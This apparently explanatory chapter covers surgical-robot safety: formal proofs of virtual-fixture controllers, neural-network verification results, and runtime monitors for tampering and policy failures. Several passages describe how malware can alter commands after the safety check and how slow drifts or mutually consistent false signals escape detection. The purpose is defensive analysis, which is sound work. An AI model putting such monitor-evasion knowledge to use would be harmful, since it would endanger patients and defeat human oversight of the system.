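For example, at a quarter of the distance *D*, the rule removes three quarters of the speed towards the boundary and does not change sideways movement. When there were several boundaries, the software applied the rule for each in turn. The designers had noticed that the calculation behaved irregularly where boundaries met at acute angles, but they did not know whether this mattered in practice.

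Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, set out to prove that the algorithm was safe. They specified that, for any arrangement of boundaries, if the tool starts in a safe place, it always remains in a safe place, however the surgeon uses the robot.

To prove such a statement, they needed a model that combined the software's separate decisions with the tool's continuous movement, so they used a logic developed for these mixed systems. In each cycle of the model, the surgeon's force changes arbitrarily, the controller runs its calculation, and the tool moves for a short time according to a differential equation. The proof has to hold for every possible change in force and any number of cycles. A program checks each step of the proof, so a reader who trusts the program only has to examine the model and the statement.

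### What was wrong with the algorithm

The team first modelled a controller that reacted instantly, and proved that the tool could not cross a single boundary in two dimensions. But the real controller could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond. A tool moving at 20 mm/s covers 0.36 mm in that time, and a faster one could cross the whole slow zone before the controller made its next decision. Whether this would happen on the real robot depended on the width of the zone and the robot's top speed.

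The researchers changed the controller to predict the tool's path until the next decision. They could then prove the design safe for one boundary, even with the delay. Their attempt to extend the proof to several boundaries failed and led them to a counterexample in which two boundaries meet at an acute angle and the correction for one can push the tool through the other.

Suppose, for example, that a wall leans over a floor at an angle of 60 degrees. The tool is in the corner, touching both, and the surgeon pushes it horizontally into the corner at 10 mm/s. The software first applies the rule for the floor, which changes nothing because the movement is parallel to the floor. It then applies the rule for the wall and removes the 8.7 mm/s directed at the wall. The remaining movement is down along the wall and takes the tool through the floor at 4.3 mm/s. If the software applies the wall rule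 first, the tool goes through the wall instead, at 2.2 mm/s.

When the boundaries meet at a right angle, the two corrections don't interfere, so tests using only box-shaped regions would have missed the problem. At an obtuse angle, each correction pushes the tool away from the other boundary.

### The corrected version and its proof

Kouskoulas and colleagues returned to slowing the tool as a whole, but only when its predicted path required it. The new controller calculates a factor *k* between 0 and 1 for each boundary and multiplies the velocity by the smallest. If the tool is 0.2 mm from a boundary and would otherwise travel 0.4 mm towards it before the next decision, *k* for that boundary is 0.5, which would let the tool just reach it. Within the slow zone, the controller also adds the growing resistance that the surgeon feels.

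Multiplying by a factor changes the speed but not the direction. A correction for the wall therefore cannot turn the tool towards the floor, and any further slowing only makes the tool safer with respect to every other boundary. In the example's corner, *k* is zero and the tool stops. This method is somewhat less comfortable to use, because a surgeon who slides the tool along a boundary while pressing slightly against it will find the sideways movement slowed or blocked too.

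The theorem covers any finite number of flat boundaries in three dimensions, in any position and orientation. The proof takes the boundaries one at a time and shows that handling each new one preserves safety for all the earlier ones. This step alone has 140 cases, which combine ten ways of calculating the resistance, seven kinds of path towards or away from the boundary, and two outcomes when the controller compares the results. The whole proof has 156,024 steps, and a laptop checked it in 70 minutes.

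This is much stronger than any result from testing, but it holds only under the model's assumptions. In the model, measurements of position and force are exact, and the response never exceeds the maximum delay. Speed is related to force by a constant, although the relation was nonlinear on the real robot. At the start of each cycle, the controller also receives information about how the surgeon's force will change until the next one. A real controller can only estimate this from the recent past, so a sudden jerk of the hand in the middle of a cycle could take the tool further than predicted. A safety margin at each boundary would probably cover the difference, but the theorem doesn't establish how wide it must be.

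Flat boundaries are also a crude description of a skull. Kouskoulas and colleagues suggest adding and removing planes during the operation to follow more complicated shapes, but this change would need a new proof. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) instead limits the tool with a surface of 989,376 triangles, updated 180 times a second. In skull-cutting experiments, operators cut more accurately and controlled the depth better with this help. The evidence for this method's safety comes from simulation and experiments, not from a proof.

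Proofs of this kind are still uncommon. *Towards Safe Robotic Surgical Systems* explains that surgical systems are too complex for most verification methods. It proves that a controller keeps a tool within an allowed distance and orientation of a beating heart. The researchers designed the controller and the proof together, which is probably easier than proving that a finished robot is safe, since the designer can avoid features that nobody can analyse.

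### A stopping rule and two ways to defeat it

A simpler rule makes it easy to see how a correct proof can fail to protect a patient. Suppose a tool approaches a boundary at speed *v*. The controller makes a decision every *T* seconds and can slow the tool at a rate *a*. In the worst case, the tool continues at full speed for the time *T* and then brakes, so the controller must begin to stop it while the distance *d* still satisfies

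*d* ≥ *v* · *T* + *v*² / (2*a*)

With *v* = 20 mm/s, *T* = 1 ms and *a* = 500 mm/s², the tool travels 0.02 mm during the delay and 0.40 mm while braking, so it needs 0.42 mm to stop. With the skull robot's delay of 18.2 ms, it would need 0.76 mm. If the controller enforces the rule and the three values are correct, the tool cannot cross the boundary.

If the registration is wrong and an artery is 2 mm closer to the tool than the image shows, the tip is already 1.58 mm past the artery's wall when the controller calculates a remaining distance of 0.42 mm. The controller brakes as the rule requires, and the tip stops 2 mm too deep. The proof is still correct, but it applies to the boundary stored in the computer, which is in the wrong place.

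The designer can add the largest expected registration error to the right-hand side, which raises the required distance to 2.42 mm. This protects the artery as long as the error never exceeds 2 mm. It also puts 2 mm of tissue around the artery out of reach, and that tissue may contain part of the tumour.

The rule also fails if malware changes a command after the controller has checked it but before the robot carries it out. Suppose the controller approves a speed of 20 mm/s when the tool is 0.42 mm from the boundary, and the malware then raises the speed to 60 mm/s. Assume that the tool reaches this speed at once and that the controller detects the change one millisecond later. By then the tool has travelled 0.06 mm, and it needs another 3.6 mm to brake because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. It stops 3.24 mm beyond the boundary. A larger margin is a poor remedy because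 the attacker can choose a higher speed.

### From the proof to the running machine

Kouskoulas and colleagues proved a property of an algorithm, which a programmer must still turn into code. Some of the same researchers had also worked on code directly. *Towards Zero Defect Surgical Robot Systems* describes their proof that part of a software library for surgical robots passes data between parallel programs without corrupting it or delivering old values. Unsafe sharing of variables between parallel tasks had made the Therac-25's overdoses possible. The presentation reports that this kind of work exposed flaws in software components, and that the researchers repaired the components and then proved them correct.

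Correct code can still fail if another program on the same computer overwrites its memory. The kernel, the central part of an operating system, is supposed to prevent this. The RAVEN II runs on Linux, whose kernel has millions of lines of code and no proof of correctness. seL4 is a much smaller kernel, with roughly 10,000 lines, and in 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. They later extended the proof, for some processors, to the compiled program that the machine runs.

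On a robot with such a kernel, a designer could put the network software, the display and the motor control into separate compartments and let only the motor control reach the interface boards. An intruder who took over the network software could then send false requests to the controller, but could not change a motor command after the check. The kernel would not protect against malware inside the motor-control compartment. Its proof assumes that the hardware works correctly and that the designer has set up the compartments sensibly.

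Secure start-up makes it harder to get malware into that compartment. The manufacturer signs the approved software with a secret key, and the robot stores the matching public key in hardware that ordinary software can't alter. When the robot starts, each piece of software checks the next piece's signature before running it. If somebody has changed the stored control program, the signature no longer matches and the robot doesn't start.

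Attestation lets another computer make a similar check. As each program loads, a protected chip in the robot records the program's hash, a short number that changes if even one character of the program changes. The chip signs the hashes and sends them to a computer in the hospital or at the manufacturer, which compares them with the approved list. The best time for this check is before the patient is anaesthetised, because a mismatch would then postpone the operation rather than interrupt it.

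Secure start-up and attestation establish only which software started. An attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved program can change its behaviour later without changing the stored copy. An approved program may also be faulty. The Therac-25's program would have passed both checks, because it was the program that AECL had released.

The designer could close the gap at the motor by moving the stopping rule into the last component before the motor, or by having the checking program add an authentication code that this component verifies. Some assumptions will always remain, such as the braking rate and the maximum delay, but a runtime monitor can test several of them during the operation.

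### What can be proved about neural networks

The skull robot's controller consists of a few dozen formulas, but a robot like SRT-H gets its movements from neural networks with millions of parameters. Researchers can still prove some properties of these networks, most commonly local robustness, which means that no adversarial change within the limit *ε* can alter the network's answer for a given image.

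The usual method calculates limits on what each layer of the network can produce and carries them through to the output. The difficulty is keeping the limits tight. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

*y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂, *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, *z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂

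Since *z* equals 2*x*₁, it lies between −2 and 2. But a program that keeps only the limits of *y*₁ and *y*₂, which are −2 and 2 for both, calculates that *z* lies between −4 and 4. This range is safe but too wide, and over many layers the excess can grow until the limits are useless. Better methods track how each value depends on the original inputs. If the result is still inconclusive, they divide the problem into smaller cases, whose number can grow exponentially.

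Research teams compare their tools every year in the VNN-COMP competition. The networks they had to analyse did not become larger between 2025, as described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and 2026. These four examples appeared in both years:

| Task | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
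| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying images into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The network in the last row is larger than the image-reading network in the rabbit experiments, which had 85.7 million parameters. However, the table gives the sizes of the networks that the organisers set as problems, and the tools did not solve every problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Nearly a third of the problems concerned tiny networks that classify sentences, and only 18 concerned VGG-16. The winner's total score shows that it solved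 at least one of these 18, but some of them altered only a single pixel of the photograph.

Results for networks trained specially to be easy to verify better reflect the state of the art. One such network classified 83.5% of small test images correctly. For 66.0%, a tool could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 in any brightness value would alter the correct answer. For another 6.6%, the tool reached no verdict within 1,000 seconds. Another network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57.2% of the images correctly, with proof for 35.5% that changes of that size would not alter the answer, and neither network is reliable enough for a surgeon to use.

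The permitted changes are also very small compared with those in an operation. One set of problems in the competition, directly relevant to robots, covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, in images of 32 by 56 pixels. An endoscope moves much further than that between images.

Larger networks also run into the memory limits of graphics processors. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the calculation between two processors and reduced the peak memory on each by 34 to 39% for one type of network, without changing the results. When a problem had to be divided into many cases, most of the memory went to data that their method did not split.

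The verification tools are programs and can be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error and the fourth-place tool made 94. The runner-up made none, although its developers had written it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as was possible for the skull robot.

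### Why "this is an artery" resists specification

Faster tools would not solve the more basic problem of specifying what a network should do. For the skull robot, "safe" meant that the tip was on the right side of every plane, which a computer can calculate from the tip's position. A network that identifies arteries should answer "artery" for every image of an artery and for no other image, but nobody can write down exactly which combinations of pixels show an artery. If an exact formula existed, the robot could use it instead of the network.

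Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from an image that an expert has labelled and proving the network's behaviour only for tiny variations of that image. The proof does not cover the next patient, whose artery may cross the duct or lie under a film of blood. If the expert's label is wrong, the proof guarantees that the network will make the same mistake on every variation it covers.

A second network can also define the images. In one set of competition problems, a generator draws pictures of a vehicle at a given distance, and the tool must prove that the network under test estimates this distance correctly for every picture the generator can draw within a certain range. Researchers could try the same with a generator that draws arteries of different widths and positions under different lighting. The proof would then depend on whether the generator can draw every kind of artery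 that surgeons encounter.

A more promising approach is to specify what the robot may do, whatever its network has recognised. An engineer can state exactly that the tip must stay within a marked region and below a certain speed, and that the clip applier must never close without the surgeon's confirmation. A small conventional controller between the network and the motors can enforce these rules, and a proof about that controller doesn't need to cover the network. However, the robot can obey every rule and still cut the wrong structure if the artery and the duct both lie inside the permitted region.

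## Monitoring a robot while it operates: what can be caught and what cannot

Engineers finish their tests and proofs before an operation begins, so the results depend on assumptions about what will happen during it. Malware may change a command after the last check, a cable may stretch, or the camera may show anatomy that the system was never tested on. A runtime monitor can detect some of these problems while the robot is operating, but it is useful only if it reacts in time and rarely stops a robot that is working properly.

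### Predicting the effect of a command

Alemzadeh and colleagues designed a monitor against the kind of malware they had installed on the RAVEN II in 2016. It works in five steps:

1. It intercepts a command on its way to the motors and takes the present positions and speeds of the motors and joints.
2. Using a model of the arm, it calculates the acceleration that the command would cause, and from this the speeds and positions one millisecond later.
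3. It compares the predicted changes with limits learned from normal operation.
4. If motor acceleration, motor speed and joint speed all exceed their limits, it treats the command as unsafe.
5. It blocks the command, and the robot either holds its last safe position or goes into emergency stop.

The calculation in step 2 uses Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a movement through time. With a time step Δ*t* of one millisecond,

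new speed = speed + acceleration · Δ*t*

new position = position + speed · Δ*t*

Each prediction took 0.011 ms on average, about 1% of the control cycle. A more elaborate method took 0.032 ms and was no more accurate overall. To save time, the model covers only three of the arm's seven joints, which largely determine the tip's position. The monitor could therefore miss a false command that only twisted the instrument.

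Over whole recordings, the model's average joint position errors were 1.0 and 1.4 degrees for the two rotating joints and 1.3 mm for the sliding one. These errors are too large to locate the tip within a millimetre. But the monitor needs only the change within one cycle, so errors have little time to build up.

The team learned the limits from 600 normal runs of the model and set them between the 99.8th and 99.9th percentiles, so that a few outliers would not loosen them. The runs repeated only two recorded movements, so a surgeon who moves more abruptly than the person in the recordings might trigger the monitor.

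The team then compared the monitor with the robot's own checks in simulation, in 1,925 runs with altered surgeon's input and 1,361 with altered motor commands:

| Altered signal | Method | Harmful changes caught | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's input | Monitor | 89.8% | 12.4% | 88.0% |
| Surgeon's input | Robot's own checks | 53.3% | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| Motor command | Monitor | 99.8% | 11.8% | 92.0% |
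| Motor command | Robot's own checks | 81.0% | 4.6% | 90.7% |

The monitor caught far more harmful changes than the robot's checks did, but it also raised more false alarms, so its overall accuracy was only slightly better. The published rates imply that about 445 of the 1,361 runs with altered motor commands were harmful. The monitor caught 84 that the robot's checks missed, but raised about 66 additional false alarms in the other 915 or so. The monitor can also block a command before the arm jumps, whereas the robot's checks often responded only afterward, so the tradeoff is better than these counts alone indicate.

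The harmless runs apparently also contained altered commands, but these were too weak to make the arm jump. The false-alarm rates are therefore poor evidence of how often the monitor would stop a robot that nobody had tampered with.

### Why the monitor needs its own hardware

If the monitor runs on the control PC, malware can change a command after the monitor has approved it, as the 2016 malware did after the robot's own check. Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore recommend checking commands as close to the motors as possible, where an attacker would have to compromise less accessible hardware.

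The last component in the RAVEN II that can do calculations is an 8-bit microcontroller on the interface board. It has 128 kilobytes of memory and may be too weak to solve the equations in time. The team suggests a separate trusted module that would make the predictions in parallel with the control software, but they did not build one. Their results therefore show how well the monitor predicts movements, but not how well it would withstand malware.

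Like any separate safety computer, the module would also need its own measurements and a program that intruders cannot change. If the readings pass through the PC first, malware can falsify them and make the prediction start from wrong values.

### Monitors that know the surgical step

The 2016 monitor applies the same limits throughout an operation, but whether a movement is an error can depend on the step. For example, opening the gripper is correct when the surgeon wants to release a needle, but not while she is carrying it. Yasar and Alemzadeh therefore designed a monitor that identifies the step, or gesture, and then checks for the errors typical of it (*Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*).

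One neural network recognises the gesture from the positions and movements of the instruments. Its output selects a second network, trained only on that gesture, which classifies the movement as normal or erroneous. For suturing, the researchers used 39 recordings from a da Vinci research robot and labelled 144 of 793 gestures as erroneous, for example because the surgeon needed several attempts or the needle holder left the camera's view. For moving blocks, they injected 651 faults into a simulated RAVEN II, and 498 of these made the robot drop the block or fail to release it.

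They scored the monitor with a measure called F1. If precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of errors that the monitor catches, then

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect monitor scores 1.

| Task | F1 without the gesture | F1 with the gesture | Average time of alarm with the gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing | 0.72 | 0.76 | 57 ms after the error |
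| Moving blocks | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1,693 ms after the error |

Giving the monitor information about the gesture made it more accurate but slower. Without this information, the average alarm for suturing came 221 ms before the error. With it, fewer than half of the alarms came before the error, and the times varied by a second or more in either direction. An alarm 1.7 seconds after a mistake can prompt the surgeon to check the tissue but cannot prevent the mistake.

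Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, addressed the shortage of recorded errors. They trained pairs of identical networks to judge whether two movements belong to the same class. During operation, the monitor compares the latest movement with every normal example in its training data and takes a majority vote. The paired networks reached F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.95, compared with 0.86 and 0.87 for single networks.

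These overall scores are probably too high. In all four cases they equal the score for the best single gesture, but an average over five gestures should be lower than that. A simple average of the five gives 0.90 and 0.91 for the paired networks, and 0.80 and 0.75 for the single ones, so the paired networks still do better. The monitor also received the correct gesture from human labels. In the 2020 study, the network that recognised gestures during suturing was right about 84% of the time, and a wrong gesture would activate the wrong error detector. Neither monitor was designed to notice a step the surgeon left out.

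Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* how later surgical monitors combined movement data with video. Most of these monitors still needed labelled errors or failed attempts to learn from.

### The smallest change a monitor can detect

The share of attacks that a monitor catches depends on how large the attacks are. In their September 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the detection floor. They considered three places where an attacker could alter the RAVEN II's data:

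- the desired position, after the software has received the surgeon's command;
- the motor torque, after the safety checks;
- the reported joint position, on its way back from the arm to the controller.

The first two alterations move the arm. The third gives the controller a false position, and the 2016 monitor would miss it because it checks only outgoing commands.

The researchers also introduced the changes over time in three ways. A step adds the whole deviation at once and keeps it, while a ramp adds it gradually. Noise adds a small random amount to each reading, and these amounts average out to zero. A neural network then examined 19 motor and joint signals in 227 ms windows and scored each window for how suspicious it looked. The team defined the detection floor as the size of change at which an altered window scores higher than a normal one nine times out of ten.

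| Pattern | Floor in the reported positions | Floor in the command data | Reported positions with a fixed false-alarm budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden step | 0.14 mm | 0.29 mm | No usable threshold |
| Gradual ramp | 1.30 mm | Not detected at any size tried | No usable threshold |
| Random noise | 0.03 mm | Not detected at any size tried | No usable threshold |

A step stands out in the command data because a surgeon's hand cannot change position instantly. A slow drift looks like a change of posture, and noise looks like tremor. Noise is easier to detect in the reported positions because the motors smooth out most of the tremor before it reaches the joints.

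The gradual ramp is the most worrying because the smallest one the monitor can detect, 1.30 mm in 227 ms, exceeds the clinical limit of 1 mm. That ramp is a drift of 5.7 mm per second. If the reported position drifts more slowly, each window looks normal, however large the total deviation becomes.

The team also tried two simpler tests that compare one signal with another. Comparing the motor torque with the reported motion revealed false position reports from 0.81 mm, but not false commands, because the arm's motion still matches the torque. Comparing the desired with the reported position revealed false torques from 0.53 mm, but false desired positions only from 2.85 mm, because the motors follow the false command and the two positions soon agree again. A more accurate controller would make this last attack harder to detect. Both tests are needed to cover all three places.

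The last column of the table matters most for surgery. The floors in the other columns only describe how well the network ranks windows, whereas a real monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If 100 out of 100,000 normal windows get very high scores because the operator moved quickly, they barely affect the ranking. But if the monitor may raise only one false alarm across those 100,000 windows, its threshold must lie above 99 of the 100, and it will catch an altered window only if that window scores higher than all but one of the normal ones. Zhang and colleagues found no usable threshold for any of the three patterns under any false-alarm limit that their data allowed them to estimate.

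All the recordings came from normal use, and the researchers added the alterations afterwards. When they set the size of the alteration to zero, detection fell to chance, so the network was not just responding to traces of the editing. But the controller and operator could not react to the false data. In a real attack, their reactions would change the other signals too, which could make detection easier or harder. For false commands, the researchers also had to calculate how the arm would have moved.

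### What false alarms add up to

A monitor that judges one 227 ms window after another makes about 15,850 decisions an hour. If it wrongly flags a share *p* of normal windows, then

false alarms per hour = 15,850 · *p*

An error rate of 0.1% sounds excellent but produces about 16 false alarms an hour. The 2016 monitor checks a command every millisecond, which makes 3.6 million decisions an hour, so it needs a much lower error rate per decision:

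| Error rate per decision | False alarms per hour, 227 ms windows | False alarms per hour, 1 ms cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 159 | 36,000 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 3,600 |
| 0.01% | 1.6 | 360 |
| 6.3 in a million | 0.1 | 23 |

To limit false alarms to one in ten hours, the slower monitor can wrongly flag only about 6 normal windows per million. By the rule for failure-free tests, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 475,000 consecutive normal windows, or 30 hours of operation, without a false alarm. The recordings would have to include different surgeons, instruments and procedures, or the result would hold only for the people and tasks in them.

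Even one false alarm in ten hours may be too many. If a dangerous change occurs once in 1,000 hours of surgery and the monitor always catches it, the staff will see 100 false alarms for every real one. They might get used to dismissing alarms, as the Therac-25's operators did.

A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring two suspicious windows in a row, although the monitor then reacts a quarter of a second later. If the windows were independent, an error rate of 0.1% would fall to one in a million, or about one false alarm in 63 hours. The actual improvement is smaller because an unusual but harmless movement often lasts longer than one window. Requiring several signals to be suspicious at once, as the 2016 monitor does with speed and acceleration, has the same weakness, because a quick movement raises all of them together.

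### False signals that agree with one another

Many monitors check for contradictions, such as a joint that moves while its motor is idle. An attacker who knows which signals the monitor compares, and can alter all of them, can keep them consistent, so the monitor detects nothing however large the deviation is. In *Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Encrypted Bilateral Teleoperation System*, Kwon, Kawase and colleagues (2024) used linked robots in the United States and Japan to demonstrate that signals can be altered without the operator being able to tell.

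An independent sensor can help against consistent false signals because the attacker has to falsify its readings as well. It is most useful when it connects directly to the separate safety module instead of sending its data through the control PC. Lowering the alarm threshold does not help against such signals.

The recordings that Zhang and colleagues used include readings from extra encoders mounted outside the RAVEN II's normal control system. During six hours under a 500 g load, with no attack involved, one joint's cable gradually stretched and the position that the robot reported for that joint drifted by 0.8 degrees from the external reading. In any single window, this drift was about ten thousand times smaller than the normal variation, and the neural network missed it. Comparing the two readings revealed the drift because the difference between them kept growing.

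A monitor that raised an alarm at every such difference would stop a robot with a stretched cable. The researchers therefore checked once an hour whether the difference matched a second sign of cable stretch elsewhere in the arm. This test resolved deviations as small as 0.65 mm. The result is preliminary because they tested one joint and had only six hourly readings per session. They acknowledge that an informed attacker who can alter both quantities can defeat the test.

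During teleoperation, the surgeon watches the arm, which provides another independent check on its position. A robot that steers itself by reported positions has no such check. If a false reading reaches its controller, the controller corrects for an error that does not exist and so moves the arm to the wrong place.

### Monitoring robots that learned their movements

Position and torque data are of little use when a robot like SRT-H misreads an image and moves smoothly to the wrong target, so researchers have begun to monitor the robot's images and the movements its learned policy plans. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure, erratic behaviour, in which the policy changes its plan from moment to moment, and steady action that makes no progress. A monitor for erratic plans would miss the second kind, such as a robot repeatedly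 pulling at tissue that does not move.

An unfamiliar image is a warning sign, but a policy can often handle one, as SRT-H did with dyed tissue. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if the images look unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

To measure unfamiliarity, they use two neural networks. The first, *g*, has fixed random values and turns each observation *o* into a list of numbers. The second, *f*, learns to reproduce these numbers for observations from successful runs. The score is the distance between their answers:

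unfamiliarity = ‖*f*(*o*) − *g*(*o*)‖

The two networks' outputs nearly match on familiar images but usually differ more on unfamiliar ones, because the second network was not trained on images like them.

To measure uncertainty, the monitor samples many possible movements from the policy for the same image. A few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right, are normal. If the movements scatter widely, the policy probably has no clear plan.

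The team tested the method on five tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair, none of them surgical. When both signals had to exceed their limits to raise an alarm, the monitor caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. When either signal was enough, it caught all the failures but flagged 95% of successful runs, which makes the alarm almost useless. A stricter way of setting the limits reduced false alarms to 16% but caught only 72% of failures. Römer and colleagues argue that early warnings justify more false alarms in settings such as surgical assistance. That may be true if an alarm only alerts a person, but much less so if it stops the robot.

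Other monitors use different rules for raising an alert. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), tested on six real-world tasks, alerts if either of its two detectors fires. *FailureSpot* (2026) scores every moment of a run and varies its alert threshold over time, since a score that is normal while the robot grasps an object may be suspicious while it waits.

### A monitor for surgical policies

Huang and colleagues tested a monitor on four tasks related to surgery. Picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post were done in simulation, while pulling back tissue and inserting a small tube were done with a real da Vinci research robot. The monitor learned from successful demonstrations how the camera image normally changes after a given series of commands. During operation, it compares the actual image with this expectation. For example, if the robot closes its gripper and lifts but the needle stays on the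 table, the image does not change as expected.

To set the alarm threshold, the team let the policy complete each task 19 times and took the highest score from any of these runs. If a twentieth successful run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new run exceeds the threshold is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. This method requires no examples of failure, but the guarantee no longer holds if the hospital changes the camera or the patient's tissue looks different.

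The team compared several monitors on 320 failed and 80 successful runs:

| What the monitor examines | Camera | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image changes, given the commands | Wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Image changes, given the commands | Fixed | 46.2% | 0% |
| Image changes alone | Wrist | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Unfamiliarity of images | Wrist | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Scatter of planned movements | Both | 29.4% | 0% |
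| Video, judged by a general vision-language model | Wrist | 17.8% | 16.2% |

The monitor works well when a camera sits close to the instrument's tip, but it misses more than half of the failures when the camera is further away. This is a serious limitation for a hospital whose robot has only an endoscope, although an endoscope can get closer than the experiment's fixed camera. The team caused 230 of the 320 failures on purpose, and the wrist-camera monitor caught 98.7% of those but only 87.8% of the failures that the policy produced by itself.

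The figure of 2.5% represents two false alarms in 80 runs, so the true rate could be nearly 9%. False alarms also accumulate over an operation. If each of the 17 tasks in SRT-H's procedure had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, and these were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.975¹⁷ ≈ 0.35

More than a third of successful operations would then include an unnecessary alarm.

On average, the wrist-camera monitor raised its alarm 0.98 seconds after a failure began. It detected simulated blood on the lens within a tenth of a second, but took 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unusual position. All the tissue was synthetic, and one person recorded all the demonstrations.

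An alarm is more useful if it comes before the failure, but early alarms are hard to interpret. In the simulations of *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), 29 to 38% of one monitor's alarms came before the failure began, compared with 7 to 21% for another. The first monitor may have detected early signs of trouble, or it may have been too sensitive and happened to raise its alarm in runs that later failed. Its rate of false alarms in successful runs helps to distinguish these explanations.

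None of the twenty kinds of failure in the surgical study involved choosing the wrong tissue. If a robot places a clip neatly on the wrong tube, the image may look familiar, the plan may be clear and the tissue may respond as it did in the successful demonstrations, in which case these monitors would have nothing to detect. Catching that error requires a second, independent judgement of the anatomy, which for now usually comes from a surgeon.

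### Handing control to a simpler controller

When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot is still in the middle of an operation. In run-time assurance, a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one when the monitor detects danger. The simple controller may do nothing more than slow the arm and hold it still. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody can verify.

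The switch must happen while the simple controller can still prevent harm. The tool in the stopping-rule example, moving at 20 mm/s, needs 0.42 mm to stop. If the monitor needs a full 227 ms window, the tool travels another 4.5 mm first, for a total of 4.9 mm. If it takes 0.98 seconds, as the surgical policy monitor does, the total is 20 mm. A failure detector is therefore too slow to keep a fast tool away from an artery. That task needs a direct check of speed and distance in every control cycle, while the slower detector can handle problems such as a slipping grip.

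Deciding what the simple controller should do is harder. Alemzadeh and colleagues propose two responses, holding the last safe position or triggering an emergency stop. Holding the position lets the surgeon resume quickly, but it relies on position readings, and if those are false, the controller may move the arm instead of keeping it still. An emergency stop locks the brakes, which works without readings but leaves the surgeon with a stuck instrument.

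No single response is safe in every situation. An instrument that holds still while the patient breathes may pull on moving tissue. Opening a gripper may release a bleeding vessel, but keeping it closed may crush the vessel. Withdrawing the instrument is sensible in open space but could tear whatever the jaws are holding. Stopping halfway through a cut may leave a vessel partly severed, but the robot should finish the cut only if it is cutting the correct vessel.

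The simple controller would therefore need information about what the robot was doing and what had gone wrong. Current programs often cannot provide either. The program that Yee and colleagues used to identify the phase of an operation on a rabbit did no better than guessing. One version of the method in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) correctly identified the type of failure on a real robot in 54.3% of cases on familiar tasks, but in only 21.7% on new tasks, where chance would give 20%.

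Surgeons and engineers can reduce the problem by agreeing on a response for each phase before the operation and having a person confirm when a new phase begins. They can also match the response to the score, so that a mildly suspicious score might only produce a warning, a higher one might slow the arm, and only the highest would stop it. Each response can then have its own limit on false alarms. One false warning an hour may be tolerable, but a false stop can force the team to convert to open surgery. If the limit for false stops were one in 1,000 hours, a monitor with 227 ms windows could make only about 6 such errors in 100 million decisions. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 hours of normal operation without a false stop.
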